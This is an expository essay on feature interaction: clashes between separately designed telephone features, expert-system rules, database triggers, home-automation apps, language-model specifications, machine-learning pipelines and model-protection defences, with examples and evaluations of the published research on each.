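| Someone Nancy has blocked | The request passes through voice mail and reaches blocking, which sends back a ringing signal. Nobody answers, so voice mail offers to take a message. | Blocking sends back a ringing signal and stops the request. Voice mail never joins the chain, and the caller hears ringing until he gives up. |
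| Anyone else, if Nancy does not answer | Voice mail offers to take a message. | Voice mail offers to take a message. |

A tester who tried only ordinary callers would find no difference between the two orders. Playing a busy tone to blocked callers would not fix the first order if voice mail also takes calls when the line is busy. *Categorizing and Prioritizing Telephony Features* (Zimmer and Atlee, 2005) favours the second order, proposing that the system should end a blocked call before anyone is connected and that the subscriber's other features should not record or display any information about it.

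Zave wants subscribers to be able to combine blocking and voice mail with three other features, and lists a further problem for each:

- **Selective call forwarding** sends certain calls to another number. If voice mail comes later in the chain, the forwarded call skips it, and nobody takes a message when the call goes unanswered.
- **Quiet Time** asks callers whether their call is urgent and disconnects those who say no. If it comes before selective forwarding, it may turn away someone whose calls the subscriber wanted forwarded.
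- **Parallel ringing** rings several telephones at once. If the subscriber's own telephone is busy, voice mail may take the call while the others are still ringing. Voice mail has to come before parallel ringing, so that it receives a busy signal only after every attempt has failed.

In a DFC chain, one order that avoids all four problems is blocking, voice mail, selective forwarding, Quiet Time and then parallel ringing. Many of the other 119 possible orders would cause at least one of the problems.

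### Adding a feature without rewriting the old ones

Precedence also makes it easier to add features such as Zave's busy treatments. Without it, a developer who added a treatment with a higher priority than the existing ones would have to write an exception into each of their conditions. Adding a tenth treatment this way would mean editing the other nine, and the conditions would then contain 45 exceptions in total. With precedence, the developer only has to give the new treatment a priority.

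This convenience depends on a deliberate interaction in which one treatment overrides another. Zave points out that the composition rule itself produces this interaction. *About Feature Interaction* describes interaction more generally as a by-product of building features as separate modules. Features in DFC therefore still affect one another, but many of the effects depend on an order that engineers can inspect and change.

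The same principle can resolve the conflict on Nancy's line. The box nearest her telephone has the first chance to handle a busy line, so the designer puts call waiting there and forwarding on busy farther out. John's request passes through forwarding, which does nothing yet, and call waiting accepts it. If someone else then calls, call waiting cannot take the call, so a busy signal travels back to forwarding, which sends the new caller to Nancy's office.

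### Who chooses the order?

Someone still has to decide which order is best, and n features have n! possible orders, so ten features have 3,628,800. Zimmer and Atlee tried to reduce the work by ordering categories of features first. They collected 352 telephone features from the Bellcore benchmark, the second contest and manufacturers' guides, and sorted them into 14 categories, such as blocking and billing. A program then ranked the possible orders of the categories by how well they satisfied a set of principles.

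Features within a category serve similar goals, so general principles do little to help order them. For example, two features might send the same call to different numbers. Zimmer and Atlee believe that only a human expert can decide which should come first.

People may also disagree about the principles. In a sample feature catalogue from Lesaint and colleagues, the call log must come before incoming-call screening, so it records the callers that screening rejects. Zimmer and Atlee's 2005 principle about blocked calls rules out such a record. A subscriber who wants evidence of nuisance calls would probably want the record, while one who wants to forget about the caller might not. Zimmer and Atlee acknowledge that no order of features will satisfy all their principles all the time.

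### Subscriptions with no consistent order

Sometimes no ordering of the features can satisfy all the rules. Lesaint and colleagues, from BT and University College Cork, study this as the feature subscription problem. A telephone company publishes a catalogue of features with rules of the form i ≺ j, meaning feature i must come before feature j. If two features must never appear together, the catalogue contains both i ≺ j and j ≺ i, which no ordering can satisfy. Subscribers choose their features and can add their own rules.

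Let H be the set of catalogue rules that apply to the chosen features, and P the subscriber's own rules. The subscription is consistent if there is an order T of all the chosen features such that

T ⊇ H ∪ P

The symbol ∪ combines the two sets of rules, and ⊇ means T includes everything in the combined set. In other words, the features can all go in one line without breaking any rule.

Suppose the catalogue requires Nancy's call log to come before call screening. She also has time-dependent routing, which sends calls to different numbers at different times of day. She wants screening to come before routing, so that unwelcome callers do not reach her other numbers. She wants routing to come before the log, so that the log contains only calls that stay at her own number. Together, these rules form a loop:

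log ≺ screening ≺ routing ≺ log

The problem appears only when Nancy has all three features. Any two of them have a consistent order, so an engineer who checked only pairs would miss it.

DFC requires features that work in both directions, such as the call log, to appear in the reverse order on outgoing calls. Rules about incoming calls can therefore also restrict outgoing calls, and an arrangement that works for incoming calls may break a rule for outgoing ones.

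A program can quickly check whether the rules contain a loop, but finding the compromise that keeps as much as possible of what the subscriber asked for is much harder. Lesaint and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. They compared several methods on randomly generated subscriptions, so their results are little evidence of how often real customers ask for impossible combinations. The calculation may not be a serious obstacle for an ordinary customer, because ten features have only 1,024 subsets and a program could check every one to see which features to drop.

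### What happened when AT&T used DFC

AT&T used DFC in at least two working systems. One was CallVantage, its first public Internet telephone service, which had 100,000 customers. According to the project history, Zave's team delivered eleven advanced features for the first customer trial within two months of starting the project. AT&T later used DFC for its internal teleconferencing service, which carried millions of user minutes each working day. A standard for programming Internet telephone services in Java also incorporated DFC.

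A typical call between two CallVantage subscribers used about 20 boxes. Bond and colleagues report very few bugs in the feature code and say that later releases were easy to develop. Most maintenance problems came from connecting the features to other Internet telephone equipment, which was still immature. The team struggled throughout the project to make the software fast enough, but eventually made it about as fast as the alternatives.

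This is good evidence that DFC could support a commercial service, but weaker evidence that it made development faster or prevented bugs. All of it comes from people who built the systems, and they do not compare CallVantage with a similar project that used another design. They also analysed feature interactions while designing the service, so their expertise may explain part of the result. Bond and colleagues admit that the industry, including AT&T, considered DFC "a radical and unpopular technology" because it put modularity ahead of performance and industry standards.

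DFC also cannot prevent every interaction by ordering the boxes, because some features communicate through the call's audio. Zave describes a conference server that calls Alice at an agreed time. Her "find me" feature starts looking for her and plays an announcement asking the caller to wait. The server treats the announcement as a person answering and asks for a PIN. Nobody enters one, so the server disconnects before Alice can answer. The call fails even though the chain has delivered every signal correctly. *About Feature Interaction* mentions a method Zave developed for removing some of these audio interactions, but the others still needed research.

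### Feature managers with tables

A designer has to know what features do before putting them in order. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003), in *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem*, consider a market in which competing companies cannot or will not share this information. In such a market, two features may run together for the first time during a customer's call. Run-time methods are meant to deal with the interaction during that call.

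Many of these methods use a feature manager, a program that controls which messages pass between the features and the rest of the network. The simplest managers rely on tables that engineers prepare in advance. According to the review by Calder and colleagues, Homayoon and Singh proposed a manager that checks the status of one feature and then looks up whether a second may start. Cain's manager sends an event only to features that its tables list as compatible.

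Looking up an answer takes little time during a call, but someone has to supply the answers. A table covering every pair of 100 features needs 4,950 entries, while describing each feature individually takes only 100. Either is hard to prepare if suppliers keep their designs secret or the documentation for an old system is missing.

Calder and colleagues found that feature managers were mainly academic prototypes, but some commercial products used similar tables. *System Description Release 4.4* (Cisco, 2007) describes a telephone switch that looks up a fixed order in a table whenever several features could act at the same point in a call. Call waiting takes precedence over forwarding on busy, and telephone companies that buy the switch cannot change the table.

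One of Cisco's rules depends on a combination of three features. Anonymous call rejection normally takes precedence over forwarding all calls, and a distinctive ringing feature takes precedence over both. If a subscriber has all three, however, forwarding comes first. Adding distinctive ringing can therefore make the switch forward an anonymous call it would previously have rejected. An engineer who knew only the rules for each pair would predict the wrong result.

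### Learning each feature's behaviour in isolation

A feature manager can also build its own descriptions by observing the features. Tsang and Magill ran each feature alone in a closed test environment, recorded a "signature" of its behaviour and stored it in a database. During live calls, a feature manager used the signatures to detect and resolve interactions. Aggoun and Combes proposed a similar method, in which a passive observer collects information before a feature goes into service and an active observer uses that information afterwards.

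These methods need a working copy of each feature but not its design documents. They can also handle an old telephone system by recording its whole behaviour as if it were a single feature. Testing each feature alone does not reveal interactions, so the manager compares the recorded behaviours.

The recordings take time to prepare, and the database grows with every new feature. Reiff-Marganiec (2002), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, adds that a closed environment is not always practical and that the manager cannot learn this way about features in other parts of the network. A signature also describes only what the feature did during the recording. Tsang and Magill tested their method in a case study and on an experimental network, but Calder and colleagues list no experimental results for the method of Aggoun and Combes.

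### Trying each response and rolling back

Marples and Magill developed a manager that needs neither tables nor recordings. It waits until more than one feature responds to the same event, and then tries out the responses before letting any of them affect the call. Reiff-Marganiec explains the method in detail. On Nancy's line, it would work like this:

1. John's call arrives while Nancy is talking to Greg. The manager prepares to send the event to all the features. Each one runs inside a program called a "cocoon", which first makes a copy of the feature so that the manager can return to its earlier state.
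2. The features respond. Call waiting tries to play a tone to Nancy, and forwarding tries to send John's call to her office. The manager holds back both messages.
3. Because it has received two responses, the manager reports an interaction. It sends the first response to copies of the features and follows any further responses until there are none left. This gives one possible course for the call.
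4. The manager rolls the features back to their earlier state and tries the second response in the same way.
5. An operator chooses one of the two courses, and the manager sends the corresponding messages to the telephones. If the same interaction has occurred before, the manager can look up the earlier choice.

Nobody on the call hears the effects of either response until the last step. The method can also find a sequence in which one feature's response triggers another feature, such as when the ringing signal from call blocking activates voice mail.

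The manager cannot detect an interaction in which one feature prevents another from responding at all. When Greg calls Nancy and call waiting suppresses the busy signal, his automatic callback is never triggered. The manager receives only call waiting's response, which doesn't show that a second feature should have acted.

The method needs no design information, but the manager must be able to intercept, delay and block every message, and to copy or reset the features. The manager must also be able to undo any effect the features have. Marples and Magill also assumed that a single point controlled all the calls. This is realistic for a company's private exchange but not for the public network, so Reiff-Marganiec extended the method to systems with several points of control.

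An operator is unlikely to choose quickly enough while John is waiting. Reiff-Marganiec therefore developed rules for choosing automatically. They remove duplicate courses, prefer those that satisfy the most features and then take the features' priorities into account. On Nancy's line, each course satisfies one of the two features, so the decision still depends on a priority that somebody has set.

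The number of possible courses can grow quickly when several features keep responding to one another. Reiff-Marganiec concluded that a manager might not be able to work through all of them during a call, and showed how it could discard unpromising ones. Marples and Magill's method ran on an experimental telephone system called DESK, and Calder and colleagues considered this the closest any feature manager had come to a real system. The method is a promising prototype, but there is no record of how it performed with paying customers.

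### Negotiating agents

Griffeth and Velthuijsen designed a system that uses negotiation to resolve conflicts. Programs called agents represent the people and features involved in a call, and exchange proposals until they find one that all of them can accept. For example, if Nancy wants to see Greg's number and he wants to hide it, his agent could offer to display only his name. The agents can negotiate directly or through a mediator, or let an arbitrator decide.

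Negotiation suits cases where people want different things, because the agents work with goals instead of individual signals. But each agent needs a description of its goals, a way to recognise when two goals conflict and a common language for making proposals. Traditional telephone networks gave features no easy way to communicate, so companies would have had to change the network to support negotiation. Negotiating also keeps the caller waiting.

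Griffeth and Velthuijsen's method ran on an experimental platform called Touring Machine, but Calder and colleagues found no conclusive report of how well it worked. Buhr and colleagues used a "blackboard", a shared store of information that agents could read and change until they agreed. The manufacturer Mitel used it in its MediaPath product. Amer and colleagues extended the blackboard technique by letting agents rate how desirable an outcome was from 0 to 100. If the agents still disagreed, the outcome with the highest rating was chosen.

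MediaPath's use of the blackboard is better evidence than the experiments that negotiation was practical, although Calder and colleagues found no conclusive study of any run-time method in industrial use. They could not explain why companies used these methods so little, but suggested that engineers may have been able to handle the interactions they encountered at design time, and that changing the network may have been too expensive.

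### Is it acceptable to end the call?

A feature manager that detects an interaction may not have enough information to choose a good outcome. Calder and colleagues report that many run-time methods simply end the call. They defend this on the grounds that a single call is very cheap, so ending it might at most annoy the people involved. An algorithm that looks for a better outcome could take a lot of computing time and still produce a result that confuses them.

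This argument is reasonable for many ordinary calls, especially if the manager can refuse a new call without interrupting an existing conversation. On Nancy's line, it could refuse John's call and leave her talking to Greg. John could try again later, and nobody would have to undo anything either feature had done.

The argument is weaker if the same interaction keeps happening. Nancy would lose every call that arrived while she was on the phone, even though she pays for two features that are supposed to prevent this. Each lost call might do little harm, but the features would be useless to her. Retrying does not always help either. Zave describes two colleagues who each use a feature that repeatedly tries to call the other as soon as both lines are free. If both features try at about the same time, both attempts fail, and the next attempts may fail in the same way.

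Ending a call also cannot undo what has already happened. In Zave's email example, an automatic reply reveals the identity of someone using an anonymous address, and stopping the exchange after the reply has arrived would not make that person anonymous again.

In an emergency, the call may be much more important than any feature. The Cisco switch therefore keeps emergency calls connected and suspends features that could interfere. During a call to 911, it disables call waiting and ignores the flash signal, so the caller cannot put the operator on hold by accident. A feature manager could handle other interactions the same way, by turning off the conflicting features and continuing with the basic call. But this would be a poor default for call blocking, because the unwelcome caller would get through.

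## Do other sets of written rules behave in the same way?

Telephone engineers often could not see how another company's features worked, so it is hard to tell how much of their trouble came from secrecy and how much from combining features. Other sets of written rules help separate these causes because somebody can read every rule. If those rules still clash, secrecy cannot be the whole explanation.

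### XCON's 6,200 rules

In the 1980s, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used an expert system called XCON to check orders for its VAX computers and plan where each part would go in the cabinets. An expert system is a program that applies rules supplied by human specialists. According to *R1 And Beyond*, by DEC's Stephen Polit, XCON had about 750 rules when Carnegie Mellon University delivered it in 1980, and 2,500 by 1984. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) puts the total at 6,200 and reports that about half of the rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week.

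Each rule had conditions and an action, like Zave's busy treatments. *Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988) gives the example of a rule that adds a power supply to an order. For this rule to apply, the program must be assigning power supplies, the cabinet must have space for one, and none can be available yet. The program repeatedly looked for rules whose conditions were met. If it found several, it used a built-in strategy to choose between them.

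Suppose a maintainer adds a rule that puts an optional part in the last free space in the same cabinet earlier in the process. The power-supply rule will no longer act on orders that include this part, even though that rule hasn't changed. Call waiting fails in the same way when forwarding on busy has priority over it. The maintainer can't find the clash by reading the new rule alone. They have to compare it with the power-supply rule, and a set of 6,200 rules contains more than 19 million pairs.

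XCON's developers limited such clashes by dividing the work into subtasks, such as filling memory slots or assigning power supplies, and writing rules that applied only during a particular subtask. They still had to make the rules act in the right order, which Neumann reports became increasingly difficult. Over the years, developers had used various tricks to force this order, which made the program harder to follow. Some rules also covered more than one situation, so a developer changing such a rule could not be sure of its original purpose.

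This last difficulty arose even though DEC had all the rules. A rule's text showed when it acted and what it did, but not why somebody had written it. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) describes this as one of the main difficulties in maintaining large rule-based systems, and calls XCON's maintenance problem a nightmare. The medical program MYCIN had a similar weakness. Its developers sometimes relied on the order of the conditions within a rule without recording why, and other people found the rules difficult to modify.

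DEC responded by developing a rule language called RIME and rewriting XCON in it. RIME let developers group rules by subtask and give each subtask a fixed method, such as proposing actions, eliminating unsuitable ones, carrying out the chosen action and reviewing the result. Its templates also restricted how people could write rules. Like Distributed Feature Composition, the chain of boxes that AT&T used, RIME made the order of actions part of the design. Neumann calls RIME a partial remedy.

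Yen and colleagues proposed letting developers choose a different rule-selection strategy for each task. For example, one rule might warn a driver about low tyre pressure and another about low brake fluid. If the program always ran only the most specific or most recent rule, the driver could miss one of the warnings, so this task needs a strategy that runs every applicable rule. If only one method should carry out a task, the program could choose the most specific one. Running one rule in preference to another therefore resolves some conflicts but would create a fault where both rules ought to act.

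It is unclear how much of DEC's maintenance work came from interactions. Wright (1993) says the most serious drawback of XCON's rules was the effort of keeping them up to date, consistent and valid. Only some of that effort concerned clashes between rules, because DEC also kept changing its products. Judith Bachant and John McDermott, who worked on the program, wrote a retrospective in 1984. According to a summary in KubeDojo's online history *The Rule-Based Fortune*, they reported that missing or incorrect rules could become rare while missing component descriptions remained a problem. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* also likens the maintenance difficulties of such systems to those of any other software.

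XCON also performed satisfactorily, according to Soloway and colleagues, though it was becoming harder to change. The evidence suggests that a large set of readable rules can become hard to change safely, but it does not give a rate of interactions per rule or per pair of rules.

XCON's numbers also provide no basis for estimating such a rate for Cyc, a much larger collection of facts and rules about everyday knowledge. Cyc's designers divided it into "microtheories", each of which has to be consistent only within itself. This suggests that they expected different parts to contradict each other, but it does not show how often Cyc's rules interfere with one another.

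### Database triggers and a loop of two rules

A database trigger is a rule that runs automatically when the data changes. It specifies an event, an action and sometimes a condition. The action can change more data and set off another trigger, so a single edit can start a long chain of them.

Alexander Aiken, Jennifer Widom and Joseph Hellerstein studied this problem in 1992, using the rule language of an experimental database called Starburst. They asked whether a set of rules always terminates, meaning that the chain eventually stops. They also asked whether, when no priority decides which rule runs first, the system's choice can change the final data or the sequence of actions that users see. A set of rules is confluent if the final data are the same whichever rule runs first.

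Two sensible rules about pay can fail to terminate:

- **Deputy rule:** when the manager's salary changes, if the deputy earns less than 90 percent of it, raise the deputy's salary to 90 percent.
- **Manager rule:** when the deputy's salary changes, if the manager earns less than 120 percent of it, raise the manager's salary to 120 percent.

Suppose the deputy earns 1,500 a month and somebody raises the manager's salary to 2,000.

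| Step | What happens | Manager | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Somebody changes the manager's salary | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 | The deputy rule acts | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| 2 | The manager rule acts | 2,160 | 1,800 |
| 3 | The deputy rule acts | 2,160 | 1,944 |
| 4 | The manager rule acts | 2,332.80 | 1,944 |

Each round multiplies the manager's salary by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. After n rounds it is 2,000 × 1.08ⁿ, so nine rounds almost double it, and the chain never stops by itself. Some databases limit such chains, much as the telephone switch did by allowing only one lookup per call.

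A tester who installed either rule alone would find no problem. With only the deputy rule, the chain stops after step 1. With only the manager rule, raising the manager's salary triggers nothing.

Aiken and colleagues detected possible loops by drawing an arrow from each rule to every rule its action could trigger. If the arrows never form a closed path, no chain can return to a rule it has already run, so the rules must eventually stop running. Each of the two salary rules can trigger the other, so an analyst would have to examine them further.

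The chain can stop even when the arrows form a closed path. If the manager only has to earn 110 percent of the deputy's salary, the arrows are the same, but the chain stops after step 1 because 110 percent of the deputy's 1,800 is 1,980, which is less than the manager's 2,000. The method therefore raises a false alarm. Later methods ruled out some of these false alarms by also analysing the rules' conditions and actions algebraically.

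Checking only whether two rules trigger each other can miss loops of three or more rules. Suppose the manager's salary affects the deputy's, the deputy's affects an assistant's and the assistant's affects the manager's. The three rules form a loop, but no two of them do. Fantechi and colleagues proved that checking pairs is enough, but their proof covers only features that can all act in the same state. The salary rules can't, because each has to wait for the one before it.

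#### When the order changes the result

A set of rules that always finishes running can still give different results depending on the order in which the rules run. Suppose a company adds a new employee to its database with a salary of 20,000. One trigger adds 500 for working in the capital, and another adds 10 percent for a scarce skill. If the 500 is added first, the final salary is 22,550. If the 10 percent is added first, it is 22,500. Both triggers work as described in either case, and the employee might never notice the difference of 50.

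An engineer can prevent this by giving one trigger priority, if somebody knows which result the company intended. Alternatively, the engineer can show that the order does not matter. Two rules commute if running them in either order has the same effect on the data and on which other rules are ready to run. If a set terminates and every pair of rules in it commutes, the set is confluent, because swapping neighbouring rules does not change the outcome.

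This lets database engineers guarantee the behavior of the whole set by checking pairs of rules, as long as they have shown separately that the rules terminate. If they rely on priorities instead, they have to consider more than the two rules that are ready to run, because the first may trigger a third that has priority over the second and would run before it. Aiken and colleagues included such rules in their test.

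Their test compared what one rule's action changed with the events and data that another rule depended on. Like Kolberg and Magill's filter for telephone features, it took little computation because it ignored many details. For example, a simple comparison would report two rules that both edit salaries even if they never edit the same person's salary.

In a later paper, Aiken and colleagues warned that rule processing "can become a nightmare for the database rule programmer" (quoted in *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules*). Their results show what sets of rules can do, but not how often company databases loop or produce the wrong salary. The mathematical evidence is still stronger than an incident report in one respect, because anyone can check that both rules work as specified and that their combination fails.

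### Home automation and links through the room

Database engineers can trace every link between triggers because the triggers affect one another only through the data. In home automation, however, one rule can set off another by moving something or warming the air.

Home automation uses rules of the form "if this happens, do that", such as turning on a light when a sensor detects someone. People can create these rules without knowing how to program. According to *SAFECHAIN* (2019), the rule service IFTTT had more than a million registered users, and in 2015 it ran 600 million rules a month.

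*Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021) describes a home with a robot vacuum cleaner and a motion sensor. Other apps respond to motion by unlocking the patio door and turning on the lights and the heater. This may be convenient when a resident walks into the room. But when the vacuum cleaner starts moving, the sensor detects it and the same apps act:

- The patio door unlocks, so a burglar could get in.
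- The lights come on, which may show someone outside whether the residents are at home.
- The heater warms the room, which could trigger another app that opens the windows.

None of these apps has to mention the vacuum cleaner. To foresee the conflict, someone reading them would have to know that the vacuum cleaner moves, that it is in the same room as the sensor, and that the sensor cannot distinguish it from a person. Zave's conference server and "find me" clashed in a similar way, because the two features affected each other only through sound.

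Rules that control different devices can also form a loop by changing a room's temperature. Suppose one rule starts the heater when the room is cold, and another opens the window when the room is warm and closes it when the room is cold. If the heater stays on long enough to trigger the window rule, and the open window cools the room enough to restart the heater, the cycle can repeat all day. An analyst who drew arrows only between rules that named the same device would miss this loop.

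*Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services* (2024) presents a method for finding these links before anyone installs the rules. The method identifies the "environment channels" each rule uses, such as temperature, and then compares the rules in pairs. In a test on 60 apps, it identified the correct channels for 56, or 93.3 percent. The comparison found 99 possible interactions. Some were interference, in which two rules could change the same channel at the same time.

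Sixty apps form 1,770 pairs, so the 99 interactions involved at most about 6 percent of them. In Griffeth's comparison of telephone features, the share was 71 percent. The definitions differ and Griffeth chose only common features, so these percentages do not show that home automation is safer. Part of the difference may be real, though, because every telephone feature modifies the same basic call, while a rule about a doorbell and a rule about a heater may have almost nothing in common.

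The researchers worked from descriptions of apps, so the 99 cases are possible interactions rather than failures counted in people's homes. Whether apps interact also depends on the building, since opening a window may change the temperature a sensor measures in one home but not in another. The researchers suggest using the home's layout and feedback from its occupants to improve accuracy. A telephone company could analyse two features once for all its customers, but a home automation company may have to repeat part of the analysis for every house.

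*SAFECHAIN* uses model checking to look for dangerous chains of rules, as researchers had done for telephone features. A model checker can follow a chain through many steps, but it can find the patio door problem only if somebody has modeled the vacuum cleaner's effect on the motion sensor.

### Written principles for language models

Companies that develop language models also write rules for how the models should behave. They collect these rules in documents called model specifications, which they use in training and evaluation. Many of the rules are broad principles, so they do not have conditions as exact as "the line is busy".

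These principles can conflict too. One might be that a model should assume users have good intentions, and another that it should not provide dangerous information. Suppose someone asks which household chemicals produce a poisonous gas when mixed. The person may want to clean a bathroom safely or to hurt someone. Both principles are reasonable, but neither includes a rule for weighing it against the other, so they don't settle how much the model should explain.

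*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a large search for such cases. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that each required a choice between two values. They gave them to twelve leading models of the time and scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. The models differed significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios, or nearly a quarter.

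The researchers treated disagreement as a sign that a specification might be unclear. To test this, they checked answers from OpenAI's models against the company's published specification. Violations were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios with high disagreement. This is good evidence that disagreement can help developers decide which parts of a specification to examine first.

The researchers identified three kinds of problem: principles that contradicted each other, wording that models could interpret in different ways, and guidance too general to distinguish better answers from worse ones. The figure of 70,000 is therefore not a count of conflicts between principles. Only the contradictions closely resemble a telephone feature interaction. An ambiguous principle can cause trouble by itself, and so can a model that fails to follow a clear one.

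Some disagreement between models may also arise because their developers wanted different answers and trained for them, even if both specifications were clear. The researchers found that models from the same family shared systematic preferences, which they describe as implicit character traits.

The figure of a quarter is also not an estimate of how often principles conflict in ordinary conversations, because the researchers designed every scenario to force a choice, as a telephone engineer might test call waiting only on busy lines. The method is better for finding weak points than for measuring how many users encounter them. Each scenario sets two values against each other, so the method does not systematically search for problems that arise only when three values interact.

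Specifications for language models also require more interpretation than the other rule sets. A telephone switch checks whether a line is busy, and a database checks whether one salary is less than 90 percent of another. A language model has to judge whether a request is dangerous and how much that matters, and its answer depends on its training as well as on the text of the specification. Researchers therefore cannot find every conflict by reading the principles, and developers cannot assume that the model will always follow an order of precedence they add.

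The researchers propose that developers clarify specifications where models disagree most. Doing so could settle the question about household chemicals but also change how a model answers chemistry students. The developer would need to repeat earlier tests, as with a new telephone feature.

### One owner or many suppliers

DEC controlled every rule in XCON, and a model's developer normally controls its specification, so rules can clash even without competing suppliers. Two rules that one person writes at the same time can still contain the salary loop.

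A set of rules is easier to repair when it has one owner. DEC could redesign its whole set of rules in RIME, while a telephone company could not rewrite another supplier's features. A database administrator can set the order in which two triggers run without negotiating with anyone. But a single owner may employ many authors over several years. DEC's developers had trouble working out what some of the old rules were for, even though they could read and edit them.

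Home automation is closer to telephony after the intelligent network arrived. A household may combine official apps, apps from other companies and rules the residents wrote themselves. The developer of an app that unlocks a door when somebody approaches may not know that the household owns a robot vacuum cleaner, and the residents may not know which sensor the app uses, so neither may foresee that the vacuum could unlock the door. Telephone companies employed engineers to examine combinations of features, but most households have nobody to do this.

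The home studies also consider that somebody may cause an interaction on purpose, a danger the telephone examples mostly leave out. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* points out that an attacker could offer apps that work correctly in isolation but become unsafe through their physical effects on one another. A reviewer who tested each app separately could approve all of them.

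## Do AI systems built from separately tested components show the same problem?

Many AI systems consist of parts that people build and test separately. Some pass data through a chain of trained models, and others give one language model tools, instructions and safety measures from different suppliers. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, the software engineering researchers Christian Kästner, Eunsuk Kang and Sven Apel compare trained models to telephone features and argue that the models are especially hard to combine because nobody can fully specify what each one should do.

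### A caption with no clear culprit

Their main example is a system from 2015 that wrote captions for photographs. A single model can now do this, so the system is mainly of historical interest, but its errors are easy to follow. It used three models in sequence:

1. A visual detector searched the photograph for 1,000 kinds of object and gave each a confidence score.
2. A language model used the names of the detected objects to write 500 plausible sentences, without access to the photograph.
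3. A ranking model compared the sentences with the photograph and chose one.

Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied the image-captioning system's mistakes in 2017. One photograph showed a "diaper cake", a baby-shower decoration, according to the shorter version of *Feature Interactions on Steroids*. The system's caption was "A blender sitting on top of a cake." The detector had reported, with low confidence, a blender that was not there. The language model included the blender in an odd sentence, which it ranked only 108th out of 500, but the ranking model chose that sentence. All three models contributed to the mistake, so an engineer who could improve only one of them would not know which one to choose.

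Another photograph showed a teddy bear, a pair of glasses and a keyboard. The caption mentioned a computer, which was not in the picture. The researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, removing "computer" and raising the confidence to 100 percent for every object that was present. The caption got worse, now describing a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, although the photograph showed no person.

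Kästner and colleagues are not certain why this happened. The extra confidence in the glasses probably favoured sentences that mentioned them, and the language model assigned a higher probability to a person wearing glasses than to a teddy bear wearing them. They add that some models may learn to compensate for common mistakes in their input. If so, correcting those mistakes removes a condition that the later models depend on, much as call forwarding removed a condition that call screening depended on.

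The teddy bear case shows that improving one part can make the whole system worse. Two photographs are too few to show how often this happens, and a manual correction may not have the same effects as a better detector.

### Are missing specifications the cause?

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* attributes these difficulties to missing specifications and compares the captioning system with tax software. Suppose one component calculates a person's income, another calculates the deductions and a third writes the tax return. Each component's output is either right or wrong for the input it received. If the return contains an error, an engineer can check the components one at a time to find the one that caused it. Fixing that component might expose a mistake that already existed elsewhere.

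No such test exists for captions. The captioning system was entered in a competition where people rated the captions and could disagree about which was best. Developers use machine learning for tasks like this because they cannot write a rule for the right answer. Even when they can tell whether an answer is right, they expect a model to get some answers wrong, so they measure its accuracy.

Accuracy scores do not combine in the way that specifications do. If a detector is right 95 percent of the time, the quality of the captions still depends on which mistakes it makes and whether the next model corrects for them. Having only an accuracy score also makes it hard to apply the formal definition of an interaction that Calder and colleagues used for telephones. That definition requires the combination to break a property that a component satisfies on its own, and the detector has no property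 that it satisfies for every photograph.

Missing specifications cannot fully explain the problem. Call waiting and call forwarding had specifications and still clashed, as did the two database rules that kept triggering each other and raising salaries. Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that specifications for ordinary software are often informal or incomplete, and that some interactions would be hard to foresee even with better ones. Their argument better explains why engineers struggle to assign blame or predict what a repair will do than why parts interfere.

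They also point out that dividing a system into imperfectly separated parts usually works. The captioning system's ranking model may learn to resolve conflicts between the other two models, for example by giving lower scores to sentences that mention people. But larger systems have more pairs of models to check. Baidu's self-driving software, Apollo, combined 18 models, which form 153 pairs.

### Defences that weaken each other

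The telephone definition is easier to apply to the defences that developers add to a model, because many have a measurable goal. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) trained more than 1,000 small image classifiers to test whether pairs of defences still met their goals when combined.

One defence was a watermark, which helps an owner prove that somebody has copied a model. The owner trains the model to give chosen answers to 100 unusual images, and a copy will give the same answers. Another defence was differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example and so makes it harder to discover whose data the developer used.

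A watermark works only if the model memorises the unusual images, and private training is meant to prevent such memorisation. The table shows how often the models gave the answers chosen for the watermark.

| Images the model classified | Watermark alone | Watermark with private training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% | 36% |
| Clothing | 99% | 30% |
| Animals and vehicles | 97% | 12% |

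The models chose among ten answers, so 12 percent is close to what guessing would achieve. Private training had already reduced ordinary accuracy on animals and vehicles from 92 to 38 percent, so that row is a poor guide to models people would use. The other two rows are better evidence because those classifiers remained accurate at their main task.

Szyller and Asokan recovered most of the watermark by exempting the 100 images from private training, but questioned whether the model still counted as private. Repairing one function meant weakening the definition of the other, as with number delivery and number blocking on the telephone.

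In some conflicts, only one of the two methods was weakened. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist images altered slightly to cause mistakes. It left the ordinary watermark intact, but the watermark made the training less effective, lowering accuracy on altered images of animals and vehicles from 82 to 65 percent. Adversarial training almost completely erased a different kind of mark, which was hidden in the training data and also consisted of slight alterations to images.

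Dataset inference, another way of identifying copies, didn't conflict with either form of training. But it could wrongly identify an independently trained model as a copy if the two models' training data were similar.

Different companies may add these defences without consulting each other. In an example from Szyller and Asokan, a company buys marked data from one supplier and hires another, which trains the model and adds a watermark. If the buyer also wants adversarial training, that training may disable the data supplier's mark and leave the buyer with weaker protection than it expected. Telephone companies faced a similar problem with the intelligent network.

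Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, give two reasons why a later defence may disable an earlier one. It may overwrite the earlier defence's changes, or it may remove a weakness that the earlier defence relies on, as private training does when it prevents memorisation. Other defences support each other. For example, protection against tampered training data and protection against altered images both make a model more resistant to unusual examples.

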